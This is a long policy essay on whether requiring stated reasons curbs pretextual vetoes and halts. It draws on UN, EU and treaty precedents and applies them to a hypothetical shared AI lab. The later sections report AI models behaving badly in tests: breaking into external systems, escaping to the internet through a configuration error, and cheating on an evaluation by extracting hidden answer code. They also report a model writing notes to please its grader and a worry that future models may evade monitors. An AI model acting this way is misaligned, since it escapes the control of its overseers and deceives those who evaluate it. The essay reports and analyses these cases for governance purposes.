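Russia gave specific reasons for vetoing the American draft on Western Sahara, which called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only feasible solution. Morocco controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front wants independence for it. On 10 November 2026 the Russian diplomat Anna Evstigneeva told the Assembly that successive drafts had marginalised the Polisario, and that the plan would have shut off other options for the Sahrawi people. She added that Russia had offered a plain one-year extension of the UN mission there, according to Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* (2026).

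Her speech identified the objectionable passage, the party it harmed and an alternative, roughly as a good risk rationale would. But it didn't establish Russia's motive. Le360's *ONU*, a Moroccan article hostile to the veto, argues that Russia wanted to please Algeria, which backs the Polisario and buys Russian weapons, and that Russia opposes American initiatives almost automatically. Russia could have had all these motives at once.

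The speech did give other governments something to answer. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, replied that former UN envoys and secretaries-general had found the original plan for a referendum unworkable. He also said the American draft would have extended the mission by a year, as Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026) reports. Lederer reported on the day of the vote that the draft would have ended the mission on 30 April 2027, after six months. Anyone with the draft could check which account was right. But the argument came too late for the mission, whose mandate had expired the day after the vote.

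In September 2026 Russia gave a legal reason for vetoing the Iran panel. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the draft "did not have any legal basis". Russia and China hold that UN sanctions on Iran ended for good in October 2025, which would leave the panel with nothing to monitor. Britain, France and Germany maintain that they validly restored the sanctions.

The American and British representatives accused Russia and China of wanting to avoid scrutiny. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Britain said Russia had received Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. The American representative pointed to a pattern in which panels monitoring sanctions on Mali and North Korea had already ended, and those on Yemen and the Central African Republic had run into difficulties.

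That is the strongest kind of evidence about motive in these debates, because the legal argument about Iran cannot explain Russia's 2024 veto of the North Korea panel. Russia may have had a separate honest reason each time, but M's partners could still use the same method. If M cited a different danger for each of three halted runs, but its own company was behind every time, they could learn more from the three halts together than from any one filing.

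Other statements would fit almost any veto and give listeners nothing to test. When Russia defended its first Syrian aid veto, its representative said that vetoes often result from a "tactical struggle" and a desire to make an opponent look bad. In late 2025 the American representative said her country used the veto only when it had a "compelling reason", which it communicated in writing.

Sri Lanka's representative observed that a state's public explanation may not be its real reason. The speeches on Western Sahara and Iran support his point to the extent that the other governments still argued about motive, even though the speeches were detailed.

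### Threats and conflicts of interest

A state can often get its way without casting a veto, because the others may soften or drop a draft once it lets them know that it will vote no. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* calls this a hidden or pocket veto and says it is very hard to document, since a draft usually becomes an official document only when its sponsors expect it to pass. Resolution 76/262 covers only vetoes actually cast. The 2012 proposal also asked for reasons when a state declared that it intended to veto.

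M could exploit the same gap. It might privately threaten to halt the next run unless its partners postponed it by four months, and then file no reasons because the run had never started. The founders could require a member to file its reasons whenever it bargained with the threat of a halt, but its partners would have to be willing to report the threat.

The Charter also has a rule based on a state's interests rather than its reasons. Under Article 27(3), a state that is party to a dispute must abstain from certain votes on settling it peacefully. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar counted 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In a rare case of compliance, Argentina cited the rule in 1960 when it abstained on a resolution about Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine territory. In March 2026 Liechtenstein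 and 13 other states circulated a draft resolution that would define "party to a dispute".

A similar rule in a shared lab might bar a member from halting a run alone if its own company was building a competing model. No one would have to judge the member's motives. But the rule would also restrict the members with the most engineers, who may be the first to notice a danger. The Council's experience suggests that the rule would also weaken over time if each member decided for itself whether it had a conflict.

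### Vital reasons that nobody has had to state

The EU has a veto, written into its treaties, that does require reasons. Its governments take most foreign-policy decisions unanimously but can take some by qualified majority, mainly those that carry out an already agreed policy. Article 31(2) of the Treaty on European Union lets a government stop such a vote "for vital and stated reasons of national policy". The EU's foreign-policy chief must then look for a solution with that government. If they find none, a qualified majority of ministers may refer the matter to the heads of government, who decide unanimously.

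A version of this clause has been in force since 1999. It originally referred to "important" reasons, which the Lisbon Treaty changed to "vital" in 2009. No government is known to have formally used the clause.

A simpler explanation than the duty to state reasons is that ministers seldom put foreign policy to a majority vote, and a government that dislikes a proposal can usually block the underlying decision, which needs unanimity, without giving reasons. The clause has therefore had little chance to restrain anyone. If founders gave M both a halt right that requires reasons and an ordinary veto that doesn't, for example over the laboratory's annual budget, M would probably use the veto.

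From 1966 the members of the European Community generally put off a majority vote when one of them said very important national interests were at stake. In May 1982 Britain tried to use this custom to block the annual increase in farm prices, but its real complaint was about how much it paid into the Community's budget. The other governments knew this, and they held the vote anyway and adopted the prices.

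Britain's partners did not have to prove a secret motive, because the British had openly linked the two disputes. They were also free to ignore the objection, since the veto was only a custom and the treaty provided for a majority vote. M, by contrast, would have a treaty right to veto and would not mention its company. But the episode suggests that states will sometimes refuse to honour a veto when the reason has too little to do with the decision, and founders could give M's partners that option in writing.

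### Border controls renewed twice a year

Suspensions are closer to M's halt than vetoes are, because they interrupt something already running. The 29 Schengen countries normally don't check passports at their shared borders. A government can bring checks back on its own authority if it faces a serious threat to public policy or internal security. It must notify the other members and the European Commission, giving its reasons, the relevant data, and the places and dates of the checks. If the threat is urgent, it can give this notice as it starts the checks.

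Governments used this power sparingly at first, often for summits or football tournaments. They have used it far more often since the refugee arrivals and terrorist attacks of 2015, and the Commission's list of notifications since 2006 now has more than 400 entries. Several countries, including Austria and France, have renewed their controls repeatedly for about a decade.

In 2022, the European Court of Auditors reported on the border controls that governments introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that governments' notifications to the European Commission did not contain enough evidence that the controls were a last resort, proportionate and limited in time. Some governments had introduced controls without notifying the Commission, or had failed to send the compulsory report afterwards. The Commission had not asked for the missing information or issued an opinion on any of the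 controls since the pandemic began.

Notifications that give little explanation do not prove pretext. The pandemic was a real reason to close a border in March 2020, and governments hardly needed to spell it out. The auditors' finding is more worrying for the long-running border controls, because those who read the notifications and accept weak reasons in an emergency may find it awkward to object later.

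A traveller eventually obtained the review that the Commission had not provided. Austria had been checking people arriving from Slovenia since 2015, and in 2019 it fined a man €36 for refusing to show his passport. He challenged the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2022 that such controls could last no longer than six months unless a new threat arose, distinct from the original one.

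Austria kept its border controls. In later notifications, it cited pressure on the asylum system, people-smuggling and the risk of arms trafficking from the war in Ukraine. Some of those dangers were new, so Austria may have complied with the rule. But a government that wants to keep controls can usually find a new threat within six months.

Under rules EU lawmakers changed in 2024, a government that extends its border controls beyond six months has to supply a risk assessment, and the Commission has to give an opinion once the controls have lasted a year. Lawmakers asked for better reasons, but they also allowed controls to last longer than before.

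The Commission's inaction is partly political, since it depends on the same governments for much of its other work. Governments also have a reason not to challenge one another, because each may want to close its own borders next year. M's partners might be just as reluctant if they hoped to use the halt right themselves. But they would be losing about $14 million a day on the earlier estimate, whereas the costs of a border check are spread over many commuters and hauliers.

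### Two ways to refuse a crop

In 2015 the EU ran something close to a natural test of whether states avoid giving reasons. A company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop for planting needs approval from the EU, and approval normally covers every member state. A new directive gave governments two ways to keep an approved crop out of their fields:

- A government could ask the company, through the Commission, to exclude its territory from the approval. It did not have to say why. If the company did not object within 30 days, the exclusion took effect.
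- A government could impose its own ban, which had to be reasoned, proportionate and non-discriminatory. It could rely on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, but it could not contradict the EU's assessment of the environmental risks.

Nineteen of the 28 governments used the route without reasons, which was open until 3 October 2015 for crops that already had approval or were awaiting it. Seventeen asked to exclude their whole territory, though Germany made an exception for research. Belgium asked on behalf of Wallonia, and the United Kingdom on behalf of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. No company objected, so none of the nineteen needed a ban that required reasons.

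Nineteen governments used the route that required no reasons and none used the other, which suggests that governments will avoid giving reasons when they can. Requiring reasons may not have stopped them, though. Most could probably have written an acceptable case about farm policy, and the companies had little to gain from fighting for markets where hardly anyone would plant their seeds.

France's earlier bans are better evidence of what a duty to give reasons could do. Before 2015, a government that wanted to stop farmers from growing an approved crop had to show a risk to health or the environment. France suspended MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, in 2008. The Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that such emergency measures required evidence of a clear and serious risk. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, struck down the suspension that November.

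The government issued a new ban in March 2012, shortly before the sowing season. The EU's food-safety agency found no new scientific evidence to support it, and the Conseil d'État annulled it in August 2013. France banned the maize again in March 2014, and the Conseil d'État annulled that ban in April 2016. By then, France had used the procedure that requires no reasons and no longer needed the ban.

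The government lost three times in court and still kept the maize out of almost every field. Each ruling came too late for the planting it might have allowed, and the government issued a new ban before the next planting. M would not need to repeat itself so often, because one four-month delay would be enough.

French ministers may have sincerely believed that the maize was dangerous. But genetically modified crops were also very unpopular in France, and the law before 2015 did not accept public opposition as a reason, which pushed governments to present political objections as scientific ones. The 2015 directive let governments cite farm policy openly or give no reason.

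The founders of a shared lab could learn from both halves of that reform. If the treaty recognises danger as the only reason for any delay, a member with a commercial worry has to present it as a danger. The member might be more candid if it could ask its partners for a postponement on commercial grounds and offer to pay for the idle machines. Even if they refused, they would know about the worry when the member next called a safety halt. The founders could also copy the 30-day rule by requiring a full risk rationale only if a partner objected to the halt, which would spare M the paperwork when everyone agreed to stop the run.

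### A refusal without reasons before the world court

Only one of these disputes reached an international court as a claim about the duty to give reasons. Bernard Borrel, a French judge who advised Djibouti's justice ministry, died in Djibouti in 1995. In 2004 Djibouti asked France for the file of the French investigation into his death. A 1986 treaty let either country refuse such help if it considered that the request might harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Article 17 required reasons for any refusal.

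France refused to release the file in June 2005, in a letter that gave no reasons. It refused because the investigating judge had found that the file contained material from the intelligence services and that releasing it would damage France's fundamental interests. Djibouti sued at the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction.

In *Djibouti v. France* (2008) the Court held unanimously that France had breached Article 17. France said it had sent another letter citing the treaty's exception for essential interests, but it could not show that Djibouti had received it. The Court added that citing the exception would not have been enough anyway, and that "some brief further explanation was called for". An explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and may let the other state change its request to avoid the problem. France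 could not cure the breach by disclosing its reasons during the case.

This ruling is useful to the founders. M's generic filing (a) does little more than cite the treaty's exception, so it would probably fail the Court's test. But the Court expected only a brief explanation, far less detailed than filing (b). It also accepted that the treaty gave France wide discretion to refuse, subject to good faith, and that the investigating judge's reason fell within the exception.

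The Court declared that France had broken the treaty and found that this declaration was sufficient satisfaction for Djibouti. It did not order France to hand over the file. It also saw no need to order France to state its reasons for refusing, because they had become public during the case, after Djibouti had waited three years to learn them.

If a reprimand were the worst penalty, M could halt the run, give a one-sentence reason with no substance, and be reprimanded long after its company had caught up.

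### Leaving the mine-ban treaty

The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines requires more of a state that leaves than the 1986 treaty required of France. Under Article 20, the state's notice of withdrawal must include "a full explanation of the reasons". No state gave notice for more than 25 years after the convention took effect. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August.

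All five relied mainly on the threat from Russia, which had invaded Ukraine and has never joined the treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The four governments also promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. Finland announced its plan separately two weeks later, and spoke of preparing in a more versatile way for a changed security environment.

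Similar wording is the usual test for boilerplate, but it is better evidence when the circumstances differ, as they do between one Facebook post and another. Four governments signed the joint statement, and a fifth made much the same argument in its own words. All five share a dangerous neighbour, so even honest explanations would probably be similar. Likewise, if three members of a shared lab halted a run over the same alarming test, their partners should not hold the matching filings against them.

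The governments have also acted in line with their written reasons. They have increased military spending and fortified their eastern borders, and officials in Finland and Lithuania soon spoke of producing mines. Few people suspected a hidden motive, so the withdrawals provide little evidence about whether Article 20 would restrain a state that had one. The long period without withdrawals isn't evidence of restraint either, because the same states felt less need for mines before 2022.

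Nobody can reject an explanation under Article 20, however poor it is. Instead, the treaty delays withdrawal for six months, and if the state is then involved in an armed conflict, it remains bound until the conflict ends. That rule kept Ukraine bound, because it was already at war when its president approved withdrawal in June 2025. The next month Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not provide for. A shared lab could not make M wait six months before an emergency halt, because the run would be over long before then.

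## Would a halting member be restrained, or would it file generic text?

Whether M files generic text depends mostly on what happens to the filing after M submits it. In the earlier example, M's ministers want a four-month halt so that a domestic company can catch up. We can compare what they would write under three possible rules.

### M under three rules

If the treaty requires only a statement, M files (a), "unacceptable safety risks", and the run stays idle for sixteen weeks. The detailed pretext (c) would gain M nothing more and would give its partners claims to disprove or quote. An honest member would more often write the detailed filing (b), since it wants its partners to fix the problem. Detail would therefore be weak evidence of sincerity until dishonest members noticed and began to write detailed filings too.

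If all the members instead had to debate the statement, their engineers would immediately ask which test M had in mind, so M would arrive with filing (c). The halt would stand regardless of the debate, as the vetoes did after the UN debates, but the debate could still shorten it. M claims in its text that the laboratory's security cannot contain the model. If the partners offered to move the model to isolated machines within three weeks, M would have to accept or raise a new objection in front of people who remembered the old one, and ministers who badly wanted sixteen weeks would raise one.

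Under the strictest rule, training restarts if M's reasons fail adequacy review. Stiglitz found that having to give reasons deterred abuse mainly when someone would review them. M would not file (a) under this rule, because doing so would gain it only the week or two the review took. Its choice would depend on what had happened in the laboratory.

| Rule | Hidden motive, and a test has just gone badly | Hidden motive, and nothing unusual has happened | Sincere fear, but M cannot show its evidence |
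|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | Files (a); the halt lasts sixteen weeks | Files (a); the halt lasts sixteen weeks | Files (a); the halt stands |
| Debate by all members | Files (c); the halt stands, but partners press M to accept a fix | Files a vaguer version of (c); the halt stands and partners grow suspicious | Files (a) and looks dishonest; the halt stands |
| Review that can end the halt | Files (c) and passes | Waits for a bad result, or argues from general uncertainty and may fail | Files what it can and probably fails; training restarts |

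Review helps mostly when M has no bad result to cite, and the member it mostly harms is a sincere one that cannot show what it knows. Given the current state of AI testing, however, M would seldom lack something to cite.

### Why a specific pretext is easy to find

OpenAI measures its models against danger thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. One way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level for an upcoming model called Astra. It published no test results, but it paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

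M could write the same sentence about almost any frontier model, and its partners would struggle to refute it. They would have to show that the model cannot do something, but failed attempts show only that it rarely succeeds. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts could expect about three successes. Better tools might raise the rate further.

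OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A reviewer who had rejected the August statement as too vague would have been wrong about the danger. A treaty could accept "cannot rule out" as grounds for a short halt, perhaps four weeks, and then require M either to report a finding or to let training resume. OpenAI needed less time than that, but it was testing its own model with its own staff.

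A single evaluation can also support opposite rationales. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

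| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A member could truthfully cite METR's estimate of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, to support a halt, or its estimate of 11.3 hours to support continuing. METR considered none of its estimates robust, and judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The founders could therefore require a member that cites an evaluation to file all of the evaluation's estimates and the evaluator's conclusion.

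M could cite even a model's good behaviour as a reason to halt. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested OpenAI would probably notice worse misbehaviour too. But METR warned that it could be more worried if future models visibly misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. In September OpenAI reported on tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of them, and Astra never did. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra was better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. M could quote METR's warning and present Astra's result as grounds for a halt. A sincere engineer might make the same argument, so a reviewer could not simply disallow it.

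Developers disagree about when to stop. Days before OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed. But M could usually find a respectable expert to support the side it had already chosen.

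### The reasons that companies gave for pausing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that attack and the Astra results as the company's reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It described the isolation and monitoring it was adding and said its largest planned run would wait for "more evidence of alignment", but it did not name a test or a score that would be enough. It restarted that run on 28 August and told the public four days later.

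Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a more useful explanation. It described three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and a fourth that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported. It attributed the first three to a test environment left open to the internet by mistake, while the instructions told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic listed what it had paused, what it had built before resuming, and what was still idle. Some training environments would stay off until an improved monitor was ready, and others until staff had reviewed them by hand, so a reader could later ask whether staff had done the reviews.

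The same post describes a proportionate response. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, a sign that it was trying to please whoever graded it. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the faulty environments and resumed. If M cited similar evidence to justify a four-month halt, someone reviewing its reasons could ask why discarding three days of training would not be enough.

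These companies stopped their own work, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. A company that halts its own work has less reason to invent a danger than M, whose partners would bear most of the burden of a halt. But the company may still gain by looking careful.

Anthropic's latest delay is harder to judge. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). UA.News' *A six-week pause and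 a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work but continued smaller-scale research. Amodei also said that the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied by January, so Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

Outsiders cannot check the dates either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company also disclosed the delay to investors in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The founders could create a similar risk by requiring a minister to repeat M's claims in a sworn statement at home, though this would help less against a government that controls its own prosecutors.

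### An order to stop someone else's model

An American order in June 2026 came closer to M's halt, because a government stopped somebody else's work. It required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both for every customer to comply. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

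In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had described, only verbally, a narrow way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic examined a report that it believed was behind the order and found that other public models not covered by the order, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. This account comes from the company that lost access to its market, and the government may have known more than it disclosed.

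How the order ended is also unclear. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but Fortune (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the department. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back by 1 July.

The order stopped the use of finished models rather than their training, and Anthropic was not the government's partner in a joint project. But by Anthropic's account, the letter was much like filing (a). The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over the supply-chain designation, so outsiders could suspect a second motive but had no way to test for it.

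### A rationale that is harder to fake

A more demanding treaty could require a risk rationale to cover five matters. For the hacking test, M might write:

1. **Capability feared.** The model can break into systems as well protected as the laboratory's own, without human help.
2. **Evidence.** M names the test, gives its full results and the forecast that they exceeded, and includes any results that point the other way.
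3. **Path to harm.** The model could leave the laboratory during training, because the training machines share a network with machines connected to the internet.
4. **What would end the halt.** Training may resume once the laboratory has isolated the machines and a named team has tried for five days to get the model out and failed.
5. **Conduct at home.** M lists the developers on its territory that are training comparable models and promises to hold them to the same standard.

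Now suppose M is lying about its motive and has good lawyers, its own engineers inside the laboratory, and language models that can write fluently about any test.

M could easily name a capability, because frontier models have several alarming ones. Naming one would help later, because it commits M to treating the next model with the same capability as dangerous.

M could not invent evidence if its partners can repeat the test, but it could choose which results to report. If M runs 20 independent tests on a safe model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise an alarm about 64% of the time, and M can report only that one. The founders could require members to register their tests before running them, as Katz and Zamir did with their experiments, so that reviewers would know about the other 19. M could still wait for a registered test to raise an alarm.

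Requiring M to state the path to harm is a better filter, because M has to explain why training itself is dangerous. OpenAI said Astra could cause serious cyber harm in two ways, through misuse by criminals or by acting without authorisation. It noted that the second danger exists during development as well as after release. If M's rationale is that criminals might use the finished model, a reviewer could ask why M did not seek a delay in release instead. M might answer, perhaps correctly, that spies could steal the weights before then. But each step in that argument would also identify a problem M's partners can fix.

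A clear condition for ending the halt would cause M more trouble, because M secretly needs four months rather than better security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's argument that pacing means allowing "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than imposing a fixed delay. If the partners isolate the machines and pass the escape test in three weeks, M loses the remaining thirteen weeks. M would therefore set a condition that takes four months to meet, or one that nobody can meet, such as proof that the model is safe. The reviewer would need engineers who could estimate how long each condition should take and propose one that could be met sooner.

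M's conduct at home is the hardest part to fake, though an honest declaration might reveal little at first. M's company is four months behind, so it may have no model that would fail the test. The promise about the future matters more, because M's company gains much less from the delay if it also has to stop when it reaches the same capability.

Such a promise would burden the liar more than the honest member. In the earlier example, the rival valued a halt at 15 units and the sincere member valued it at 10, so any equal burden large enough to stop the rival would also stop the sincere member. Suppose that writing a rationale is still a burden of 6 units for each of them, but the promise adds 1 for the sincere member, which would want its own developers to stop anyway, and 12 for the rival. The sincere member gains 3 by halting and the rival loses 3, so only the sincere member halts.

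This works only if the partners can inspect M's company later and penalise M for breaking its promise. It also fails to prevent two kinds of pretext. A member with no AI industry loses nothing by making the promise, and could still be halting the run to win a tariff dispute. A member that wants to keep a powerful model away from a rival might willingly stop everyone, including itself.

### What an honest member could not show

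Good evidence often arrives only after something has gone wrong, which is too late for a halt meant to prevent the first accident. In a follow-up to its August post, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after staff who used it encountered new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed.

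A strict evidence rule would therefore favour halts that follow an incident over those that try to prevent one. Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident and might have failed such a review, even if it was wise. Reviewers could allow for some preventive halts by accepting a security weakness as evidence, without requiring proof that the model would exploit it.

An honest member may also depend on its partners for evidence. METR noted that its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR made no changes that it considered problematic, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. In a shared lab, the managers might want to continue a run that M wants to stop, so M would need the right to run its own tests and give the results to the reviewer without the managers' approval.

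### Stopping first and writing soon after

American drug regulation already lets a regulator stop dangerous work before its full reasons are ready. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a clinical trial on hold on grounds that include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to patients. Unless the danger is immediate and serious, the agency first tries to settle the problem with the company running the trial. It may then order the hold by telephone with a brief explanation, but it must send a written one within 30 days. The company cannot resume the trial until it has answered the objections and the FDA has allowed it to proceed. The FDA normally has 30 days to respond to a complete answer.

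A hold protects safety while the two sides exchange reasons, which would suit a member with a sincere, urgent fear. But unlike the FDA, which sells no competing drug, M has a company that would profit from the delay. Allowing M thirty days to write its reasons would alone give it a quarter of the time it wants. A shared lab could require a few lines of explanation with the halt, a full rationale within seven days, and a ruling seven days later. A pretextual halt would then last about two weeks if the ruling went against it, and the treaty could bar a second one on the same grounds.

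### Reasons for resuming

The founders could also place the main burden on those who want to continue. Any member could stop the run with a short notice, and the partners would then have to show they had met an agreed safety standard before training resumed. UA.News reports that Amodei wants American law to require a risk assessment before each training run, which would put a similar duty on those who proceed. OpenAI applies the idea on a much smaller scale. When its monitors raise their highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

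OpenAI's next pause suggests what reasons for resuming might contain. In September 2026 a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported finding no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

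That account names the test, the failures and the repairs, so an outside reviewer would have plenty to check. But OpenAI did not publish it until 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. The day before publication, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A shared lab would need the reasons before training resumed, and someone independent to check the repairs.

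Under such a rule, M's motive would matter much less. If nothing was wrong, the partners could show within days that they met the standard, and M would get little of its four months. If something was wrong, the delay would be longer, but the laboratory would have needed a longer delay anyway. The staff with the best access to the evidence would also have the strongest reason to produce it, which would help a small member unable to build a technical case itself.

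The partners also have an interest in passing the test, because they want the model, so they might produce boilerplate of their own, such as a promise that they had "strengthened safeguards". They could never prove that a model is harmless, for the same reason that they could not refute "cannot rule out". The rule would work only if the founders had agreed on a standard short of proof and let someone other than M and the partners decide whether the laboratory met it.

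### When review would cost more than it saves

Suppose that over several years adequacy review prevents five pretextual halts and one sincere one. The review is worthwhile only if losing the sincere halt does less harm than the five pretextual halts would have done. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the ratio.

On the earlier estimate for a $20.6 billion cluster, a four-month halt wastes about $1.7 billion of hardware. Call that *C*. Preventing five pretextual halts saves 5*C*, or $8.6 billion. If review also blocks the sincere halt, the machines keep running, which saves another *C*, but the members face the danger that the halt would have averted. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster that the halt would have prevented and *H* the harm it would do. Review then pays if

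*pH* − *C* < 5*C*, or *pH* < 6*C*

which is about $10.3 billion. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, review pays only when the chance of it is below about 1%. A member that halts out of real fear may well think the chance is higher. If the worst outcome is a break-in that would do $5 billion of harm, review pays even if the break-in is certain.

*C* includes only hardware costs, and adding the other costs of a halt would make review more attractive. The founders could also reduce the damage from a wrong rejection. If a failed rationale allowed training to restart only on isolated machines, and isolation removed nine-tenths of the danger, review would be worthwhile up to a chance of about 10% in the $1 trillion case, before counting the cost of isolation.
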